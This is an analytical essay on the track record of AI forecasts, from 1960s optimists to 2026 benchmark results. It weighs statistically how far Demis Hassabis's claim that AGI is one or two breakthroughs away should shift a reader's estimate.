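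John McCarthy changed his mind even more than Good did. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977, when he estimated that 1.7 Einsteins were needed, he allowed five to 500 years, and a year later he gave the same range for household robots. He did not say which discoveries he had in mind, so nobody can check how many have been made.

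Two assumptions seem to have encouraged the early optimists. One was that working out how people think would take only a matter of years. The other was that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that played it well would use general principles that worked on other problems. Deep Blue eventually beat Kasparov, but it could only play chess.

Some also thought hardware was nearly all that was missing. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said he doubted that the IBM 704 could be as intelligent as a person "in fairly broad areas" if it had more memory, but that it was still possible. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than that computer. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, was on the same panel. When Minsky offered bets on what the 704 would eventually do, Pierce asked, "Will I live so long?" McCarthy told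 Pierce that his general picture of the field was almost completely false, and Pierce answered that he was not at all converted.

The best forecast at that panel may have come from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He suggested that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component did an easily described job. This is a fair description of a neural network. He thought designing such a computer might take "very penetrating insights", and he gave no date.

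### The 1972 poll and the quiet years

Most of the famous optimists' colleagues disagreed with them. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported a poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long it would take to build a computer with the intelligence of an adult human.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | 1992 |
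| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 2022 |
| more than 50 years | 42% | none |

The 59 percent in the first two rows were too optimistic, and the other 42 percent are still right (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding).

*Michie Survey*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, notes that Michie says very little about the poll's method and that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. There seem to have been only five possible answers, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have chosen 50. Still, the poll covers far more people than the quotations do. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* compares it with about a dozen other forecasts from before 1980 in the main collection. The typical respondent in 1972 also expected about as long a wait as respondents to surveys some four decades later.

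Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early forecasts had gone so badly. The main collection has only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power.

AI had another boom in the 1980s, mostly in expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. By 1986, one that configured computer orders was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. Minsky told Fortune in 1984 that such systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques and that real advances would need future breakthroughs. That same year, Drew McDermott, moderating a panel of senior researchers, warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter".

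After a burst of promises of human-level machines, AI researchers made very few for two decades, so such promises have not been continuous since the 1950s.

### Always 15 to 25 years away?

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the most quoted study of these forecasts. It draws on 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and reduces each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The forecasts most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, with 34 of the 95, or 36 percent, falling 16 to 25 years after they were made.

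One study tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasts for which it could estimate how long the forecaster had left to live, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death, so the forecasts did not fit the joke.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) claimed that experts' forecasts of human-level AI were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Of 62 forecasts by supposed experts, 34 percent put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 39 percent of the 33 by non-experts. The claim spread widely, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that it rested on a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It did have a column for how the forecaster had reached the date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". That entry seems to have meant that the forecast relied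 on an expert's intuition instead of a model or an argument, and it appeared on exactly 62 forecasts, the same number that had been attributed to experts.

An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert. Good, Moravec, Rodney Brooks and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong counted the forecasts again, grouping them by the forecaster's field.

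| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working specifically on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups clearly differ. AI researchers in general were about half as likely as AGI researchers to expect the milestone in 10 to 25 years. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, so the difference probably reflects who enters the field more than who is better informed.

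Another of the study's arguments is weak even without the error. Armstrong and Sotala noted that 15 forecasts had already failed and that their time spans resembled those of the newer ones, so the newer ones might suffer from the same biases. But if people have always tended to guess about 20 years, the oldest guesses will fail first because they come due first, and their failure doesn't show whether the latest guess is wrong.

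The collection is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts and found that about 70 percent came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. (He lists 29 others, which would make 75 forecasts and lower the share to 61 percent.) The idea that "experts always say 20 years" largely describes these three groups. The contractors who searched for forecasts worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, so people from another circle might have found a different set.

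In a companion review, Muehlhauser (2016) judged by eye that the median forecast had moved about one year later each year, as fusion forecasts did in their worst decades. He suggests, plausibly, that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive will not say less than ten years, because they see no path to it, or more than 50, because that sounds overconfident.

Of the surveys, he most trusted a 2014 poll of the 100 most-cited living AI scientists. Their median answers gave a 10 percent chance by 2024, and a 50 percent chance by 2050, of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. He confidently predicted that no such machine would exist within ten years, and in 2026 that prediction proved correct.

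### Forecasts that were too slow

While the dates for human-level AI kept slipping, AI passed several specific tests much earlier than forecasters expected. The best-known case is the board game Go. In 1997, after Deep Blue's win at chess, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer" (reprinted in the Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence*). He had good reason, since a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months of learning the game.

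Bob Myers, who ran a website on computer Go, told the Taipei Times (2006) that playing Go with the methods used for chess would take about 10²⁷ times as much computing power as chess did. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that increase takes about 135 years, which is why he expected it in the 22nd century. (The newspaper's website prints the figure as 1,027, which would have taken only 15 years.) Like Rutherford on atomic power, Myers was right about the method he was discussing, but the same article describes a team at Microsoft that was already trying another method, teaching a computer from a database of professional games.

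In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might beat a top player without a handicap in "maybe ten years", adding that he did not like to make predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned from human games and then by playing against itself, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Experts at the time still thought such a win was at least a decade away, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016). In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

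Forecasting errors are easier to measure in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four tests. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best score at the time was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and just over 50 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the score reached 50.3 percent in June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. By early 2025 a model had scored 97 percent on a 500-problem sample of the test.

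Bad luck explains little of the miss. The 50.3 percent result came out on the day the forecasts came due, so the miss would have looked smaller a day earlier. But Steinhardt had paid a group of forecasters with a good track record about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and they thought such a score would be on the high side even for 2026. He himself had found the original forecasts surprisingly optimistic. Progress was also faster than expected on a test of general knowledge (68 percent against a forecast of 57), but slower on making image recognition harder to fool.

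The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* shows the same error among a much larger group. In the 2022 tournament, 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave probabilities for several AI milestones that have since been reached.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
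|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on a general knowledge test (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on a reading test (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025).

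One such surprise would be weak evidence. Four are stronger evidence, but much weaker than four independent surprises would be, because the same improvement in language models was behind all of them. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

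In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver said AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By the summer of 2026, as Cowen had predicted, several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

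| Forecast | Milestone | Horizon, far end | Reached | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | a computer beats the best people at Go | 100 years | 2016 | 0.2 |
| Coulom, 2014 | a computer beats a professional at Go without a handicap | 10 years | October 2015 | 0.15 |
| Steinhardt's forecasters, 2021 | about 50% on MATH | 3.9 years | June 2022 | 0.2 |
| Silver, 2025 | AI matches the best human forecasters | 15 years | 2026 | under 0.1 |

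AI has improved greatly at mathematics since the 2025 gold medals. Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, and by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open research questions with computer-checked proofs, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Armstrong and Sotala noted in 2012 that mathematicians seldom try to predict when major problems will be solved, because insight is hard to forecast.

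### What errors in both directions support

The forecasts that proved too optimistic were about AI matching or surpassing people at everything, while those that proved too pessimistic were about single tests. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the Olympiad that forecast dates for AGI are also too late. The early researchers made a similar mistake when they expected general intelligence to come with chess. This objection weakens as AI passes more varied tests.

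The blog behind *Hurtling through 2026* published ten forecasts in January 2026, giving about an 80 percent chance of AI doing each easier task within the year and about 20 percent for each harder one. Progress by August was uneven. Mathematics was well ahead of schedule, but no AI was close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests on its own, one of the harder tasks.

The failed dates for AGI are also weak evidence about how much longer it will take. Every date up to now would have failed whether AGI comes in 2028 or in 2128, and Good, McCarthy and Simon were working with methods that hardly anyone now expects to lead to AGI. The failures do count against the forecasters' judgment, and against the idea that AI researchers can tell when the last obstacle is gone.

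Experts predict best when they quickly learn whether they were right, according to research that Armstrong and Sotala summarize. Forecasters of AI test scores get this quick feedback, and their forecasts have improved. After the surprise of 2022, Steinhardt made a forecast for the following June, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the actual MATH score, 69.6 percent, was slightly below the middle of his range. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected AGI fairly soon. Their median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent, though the best score had jumped from 2 to 24 percent around the time they were answering. They were too optimistic about a programming test (forecast 88 percent, actual 80.9 percent)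 and much too pessimistic about the combined revenue of three AI companies (forecast $16 billion a year, actual $30.4 billion).

Forecasters don't get this kind of feedback on AGI dates until it is too late to use. Skill at predicting test scores doesn't seem to help in choosing between AGI dates either. In the same survey, people who expected AGI by 2030 predicted scores about as well as people who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because one thinks the tests measure progress toward it and the other does not.

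The record supports a wide range of possible waits. If a ten-year forecast is wrong by as much as Coulom's was in one direction or Good's in the other, the wait could be anything from 18 months to 40 years or more. Muehlhauser gave a similarly wide range in 2016, with a 70 percent chance that the wait would be between 10 and 120 years. He called even that estimate unstable, and its lower end has just passed.

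## Weighing the statement that AGI is one or two breakthroughs away

Most early AI forecasters named a date without saying what was missing. Hassabis addressed both in December 2025, when he said AGI was five to ten years and one or two big breakthroughs away. He has restated the forecast at least six times since, and both the date and the number of breakthroughs have changed.

### How his forecast has moved

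| When | Wait he gave | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 20 years | about 2030 |
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | "a very good chance" within 5 years | by 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
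| July 2026 | 2 to 5 years | 2028 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 |

The 2010 entry comes from Hassabis's memory. In an April 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI Is Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution*, he said that DeepMind's founders had extrapolated computing power and algorithms when they started the company and expected AGI in about 20 years. His co-founder Shane Legg published such predictions on a blog, where anyone can check them. The January 2025 figure appears in the essay *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, the March one in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, and the July one in The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*.

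During 2026 the far end of his range came seven years nearer, whereas the expected date for a fusion plant slipped by 19 years in its worst decade. That counts in his favor. But his October 2026 forecast is nearly the same as his January 2025 one, and both roughly fit the date he gave in 2010. Over the whole period, the time left until his forecast date has shrunk by about a year every year, as it would on a real schedule. The exception was 2025, when he added five years to the far end within about two months, which suggests the range isn't very precise.

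Other forecasters changed their timelines in the same way. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. Hassabis is probably responding to the same news.

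Some of the seven-year change may also come from an easier milestone, if Hassabis no longer requires physical abilities for AGI. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the creativity of Einstein or Picasso. He also required physical intelligence, the control that athletes have over their bodies, and said robots were "way off". In April he defined AGI by cognitive abilities alone, and the October reports describe it the same way.

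Secondhand reports of Hassabis's dates are as unreliable as those of Minsky's. He spoke at Stanford University in May, on the Friday before The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026) appeared. The automatic transcript in McDowell (2026) gives his date as "20, 30 plus or minus a year", which could be misread as 20 to 30 years. He evidently said 2030, since Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he expected AGI around then, with 2029 a possibility. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), changed the Stanford date to three to five years, give or take one, and placed the talk in June.

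### The gaps he named

| Gap | What Hassabis finds missing | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | a model stops learning when its training ends | faster learning within a session |
| Memory | a model keeps everything in one long text instead of storing what matters | no clear change |
| Long-term planning | a model can't plan years ahead | much longer tasks, if a computer can check the result |
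| World models | a model has only a rough grasp of how physical things behave | interactive simulated worlds |
| Consistency | a model fails at elementary things when someone rephrases the question | unclear |
| Original ideas | a model solves problems but doesn't pose the important ones | still short of people |

Hassabis named six gaps but expects only one or two breakthroughs. One discovery could close several gaps. World models, for instance, might also let a system plan, because it could predict the results of an action before taking it. But he has not said which breakthroughs would close which gaps, and if each gap needs its own discovery, AGI would take six breakthroughs.

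He has also become less sure that anything is missing. In December he suspected that one or two breakthroughs would prove necessary, and in January he still leaned that way. In April he put the chance that something is missing at 50/50, both in the podcast and in another interview. The AI Corner reported that he thought at most one or two pieces were missing.

The gap in planning has narrowed most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By November, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon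 was doubling every 3.6 months.

The evidence on continual learning is mixed. In January Hassabis said nobody had solved it, and in April he still listed it as missing. He thinks the brain solves the problem partly in sleep, when it replays the day's memories and works some of them into what it already knows. Google had released a first version of a system that adapts to its user, which he called baby steps. Models have, however, become far better at learning unfamiliar tasks on the spot. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in environments they have never seen, and LeoDex's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported that leading models scored below 1 percent. In September OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra did so well that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the test saturated. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, praising how efficiently the model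 learned. That is progress, but a model that learns a game in one session and has forgotten it by the next still has the gap Hassabis described.

Models have improved least at judgment and original ideas. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test", which Kanchwala describes, is much harder. It would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In October he still thought today's models lacked the consistent reasoning and original ideas that AGI would have, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind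 змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

### Other people's counts

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an audience in Cambridge, England, in November 2023 that larger language models would not be enough to reach AGI and that another breakthrough was necessary. He gave no date, and it is hard to say whether the breakthrough has come. Since 2024 companies have trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers, and this has produced large gains in mathematics and programming. But reinforcement learning is decades old, so one could also call this a known method with more computing power.

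Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the 2014 translation network and later co-founded OpenAI, said in a podcast interview in November 2025 that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person was five to 20 years away. Hassabis disagreed two months later, saying "we never left the age of research", according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026). Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, regards large language models as a dead end for reaching human-level AI and wants to build on world models instead. Hassabis is sure that language models will be a key component and is unsure only whether they will be the whole system.

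LeCun and Hassabis therefore can't be counting the same thing, because LeCun starts from a design that nobody has built at full scale and Hassabis starts from today's models. Each speaker also places the missing piece in the area his own organization works on. LeCun has founded a company to build world models, and Sutskever's company presents itself as a research laboratory. Hassabis told the podcast in April that his company and Google had made about 90 percent of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and that he would bet on them to make any that were missing. This doesn't show that any of them is wrong, since people also choose their work based on what they believe.

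### A milestone that may have passed

On September 3, 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that he had already conceded that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". At another point he said more plainly, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, wrote that AGI had arrived.

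Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) collected objections to the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney noted that OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", which depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. Elsewhere, OpenAI has defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without saying which humans or at what. The ARC Prize Foundation saw real progress in Astra but did not claim it was AGI. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

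If Brockman is right, Hassabis's December 2025 forecast came true after nine months, which gives a delay ratio of about 0.08. By Hassabis's definition, the forecast is still open. He had objected in January to turning AGI into a marketing term, and he should be scored on the definition he gave then. But the dispute weakens any count of missing breakthroughs, because the number depends on how the speaker defines AGI. Brockman's remark is also nearly impossible to score, because he named no test that Astra had to pass and left readers to decide whether it qualified.

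### How far a statement should move a belief

A likelihood ratio is how much more often people make a statement when it is true than when it is false. To update a belief, multiply its odds by this ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years. Suppose also that a leading AI scientist would predict this 80 percent of the time if it is true and 40 percent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. The reader's odds were 1 to 4, so after hearing the prediction they should be 2 to 4, a probability of 33 percent.

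Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such situations, AGI arrives within five years in 20, and the scientist makes the statement in 16 of those. The scientist also makes it in 32 of the other 80. The reader therefore hears the statement 48 times, and AGI arrives within five years in 16 of those cases, or a third. If the scientist says nothing, AGI arrives within five years in only four of the remaining 52 cases, so the reader's belief should fall to about 8 percent.

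The 80 and 40 are invented. They can't be estimated from the historical record of claims alone, because the ratio also depends on how often technologies arrived, or failed to arrive, without anyone making a claim. Still, trying other numbers shows what matters.

| Says it when true | Says it when false | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 22% |
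| 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |

A speaker with a financial stake belongs nearer the top of the table, because someone who is raising money has a reason to make the statement whether or not it is true. At Stanford, Hassabis complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" and suggested that they might be trying to raise money. He has motives too, apart from Google's interest in selling AI. He told Axios that he had deliberately used "a little bit provocative" language, such as saying that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity, to make governments and economists take the matter seriously. In January he had called Elon Musk's talk of the singularity very premature. Language chosen to provoke should hardly change anyone's estimate. But a stake is only a reason to lower the ratio, not to ignore the statement, as the officials' forecasts of the COVID-19 vaccines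 showed.

Naming an obstacle raises the ratio, because a speaker who only wanted to excite investors would have little reason to volunteer that today's systems can't keep learning, and because outsiders can check whether the obstacle is still there. The essay on what Hassabis thinks is still needed draws the opposite lesson, arguing that a list of unsolved research problems doesn't fit with a date three to five years away, particularly when he seems unsure that the list is complete. Several of these problems are old. Researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning, an approach to long-range planning, in the early 1990s. This is a good objection to his date, but not a reason to doubt his sincerity.

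A forecaster's past dated predictions are probably the best evidence for how much weight to give a new one. Musk said in December 2025 that AI would reach AGI in 2026, according to LeoDex, so his deadline is the end of this month. His promises about self-driving cars were already years overdue when he said it, and a listener who knew that had little reason to change their own estimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, which gives him until January 2028. Hassabis has no AGI date that has come due, but he does have one relevant success. As he recalls it, most people thought that predicting the shapes of proteins was 10 or 20 years away when his team decided that the problem was ready to be solved, and then solved it.

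Agreement among the heads of AI laboratories is weaker evidence than it seems, because they read the same papers, compete for the same investors and answer each other in interviews. Five independent statements with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a 20 percent belief to 89 percent, but five statements from this group may add little more than one. A reader who already follows the test results has also taken into account most of what the laboratory heads know. Hassabis can still add his knowledge of models that Google hasn't released and research it hasn't published.

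The same caution applies to base rates. The 27 percent rate at which past promises came true on time already accounts for a promise having been made. Doubling the odds because Hassabis made one would count his statement twice and wrongly raise the probability from 27 percent to about 43 percent.

### The case for discounting the claim

The simplest reason for caution is the record of past promises. The typical delay ratio was about 1.7 counting each technology once and 2.4 counting all 26 promises. Nobel prize winners and program heads made some of those promises, so Hassabis's standing is not a reason to exempt his statement from this record.

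Self-driving cars seem the closest precedent, because the early demonstrations were impressive but fixing the rare failures took most of the time. METR's headline time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and the horizon at 80 percent success is much shorter. In May the longest published horizon at 80 percent was 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Very few jobs could be done with even an 80 percent success rate. Hassabis calls today's systems "jagged intelligences" because they do astonishing work on one wording of a question and fail on another, and he says a general intelligence shouldn't have such holes.

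AGI is a vague goal, which makes the problem worse. Kennedy's Moon landing had an undisputed finish line, but AGI has several, some of them decades apart. A vague goal can lead to delays, but it also lets a speaker declare success early, as Brockman did.

### The case against discounting

AI researchers can test an idea in days or weeks, so by this argument AI belongs with the Moon landing and the COVID-19 vaccines rather than with fusion.

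Progress has also been measurable and steady. The essay *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* argued early in 2026 that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and that this pointed to a median of three years to AGI. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. In November, time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

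Extrapolating the trend in task length shows where such optimism comes from. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 50 times a working week of about 40, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would finish year-long tasks by the middle of 2028. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would do so in early 2030. Hassabis's latest forecast, 2028 to 2029, falls in between.

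ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress, so it hardly affects the date.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a more serious problem. He estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with human working time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. An easy early stretch like this would make past growth in time horizons look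 faster than later growth will be. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose roughly evenly, which supports extrapolation for now, but few of the tasks took people longer than a day.

Investment is the weakest argument. Hassabis calls computing power the biggest bottleneck, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips. But self-driving car makers also had plenty of money and were still late.

AI may be speeding up its own development, which has no precedent among the 26 promises. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a set of benchmarks had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). At OpenAI, earlier models did a significant part of the work of supervising Astra's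 training. In May, Hassabis spoke of "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers more productive but the systems don't yet improve on their own.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both cases are right about different parts of the problem. When a computer can check an answer, a model can try again if it fails. If each attempt succeeds half the time and the attempts are independent, five of them will produce at least one correct answer 97 percent of the time, and the checker will pick it out. Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of checker to determine what to reward. This explains why models have improved especially quickly at programming and mathematics, and why forecasters have so often underestimated how quickly test scores would rise.

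There is no quick test of whether a research direction is a good choice, and the result may take years to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". So the quick, cheap tests that make AI look like the Moon program exist mainly for the skills that are already improving fast. Where those tests don't exist, AI is closer to gene therapy, which took decades to go from a working idea to a reliable treatment.

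Hassabis's definition of AGI covers both kinds of skill, so AGI's arrival depends on the one that develops more slowly. The extrapolation to 2028 is therefore better read as an estimate of when AI will do very long pieces of checkable work. That would be an enormous change, and OpenAI might well call it AGI. The main uncertainty is whether skill at checkable work carries over to other work. If it does, or if AI programmers speed up research enough to close the other gaps, assuming the full historical delay will prove too pessimistic.

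### The forecasting panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a different milestone in April and May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much as the human labor.

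The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance at 25 percent by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median date of 2047. News reports tend to quote only the 2050 date. Once the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't come this century is included, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, reaching 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

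This milestone requires great breadth, since a single profession could delay it, but it doesn't require an AI as original as Einstein. Hassabis therefore expects something arguably harder, about 20 years sooner.

The panel's forecasts may be too slow. It forecast that by the end of 2026 the longest tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time would take people about three and a half hours. Mythos came within half an hour of that on May 8, before the survey had closed. In an earlier round, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median forecast of a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI's help in November 2026. The panel had thought such a result more likely than not, so its forecast was not far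 off, but the result came early.

The question's wording may add years to the forecasts, because panelists were asked when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 might reasonably add time for colleagues to agree, and the reactions to Astra suggest that this could take a while. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with such wording before. A comment under its *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for revising an earlier report after critics found an error in how it had presented a similar question.

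These early misses don't prove that the panel's AGI date is wrong. There is also little reason to prefer one group's median to the other's. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

### What each comparison implies

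The table applies the main comparisons to AGI as Hassabis defines it, except in the panel's row, which uses the panel's own milestone. The years count from December 2026.

| Comparison | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 past promises, applied to his December 2025 forecast | 4 to 12% | 27% | about 2049 |
| The same promises, applied to his October 2026 forecast | 27% | 64% | about 2034 |
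| Time spent since the field began in 1956 | 4% | 13% | 2096 |
| Time spent since neural networks took off in 2012 | 18% | 42% | 2040 |
| Since 2012, with research now at twice the pace | 30% | 59% | 2033 |
| Two breakthroughs missing, one every five years | 12% | 59% | 2035 |
| Four breakthroughs missing, one every five years | under 1% | 14% | 2045 |
| Forecasting panel | well under 20% | under 20% | late 2050s |

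The first two rows use the same history and the same speaker, but their dates for even odds are 15 years apart because the delay ratio multiplies whatever wait he named. This makes the discount fragile, since it depends heavily on which interview the reader picks. It also makes AGI look much more likely when he shortens his forecast, which is odd because past speakers who named short waits, such as Musk, did no better than those who named long ones.

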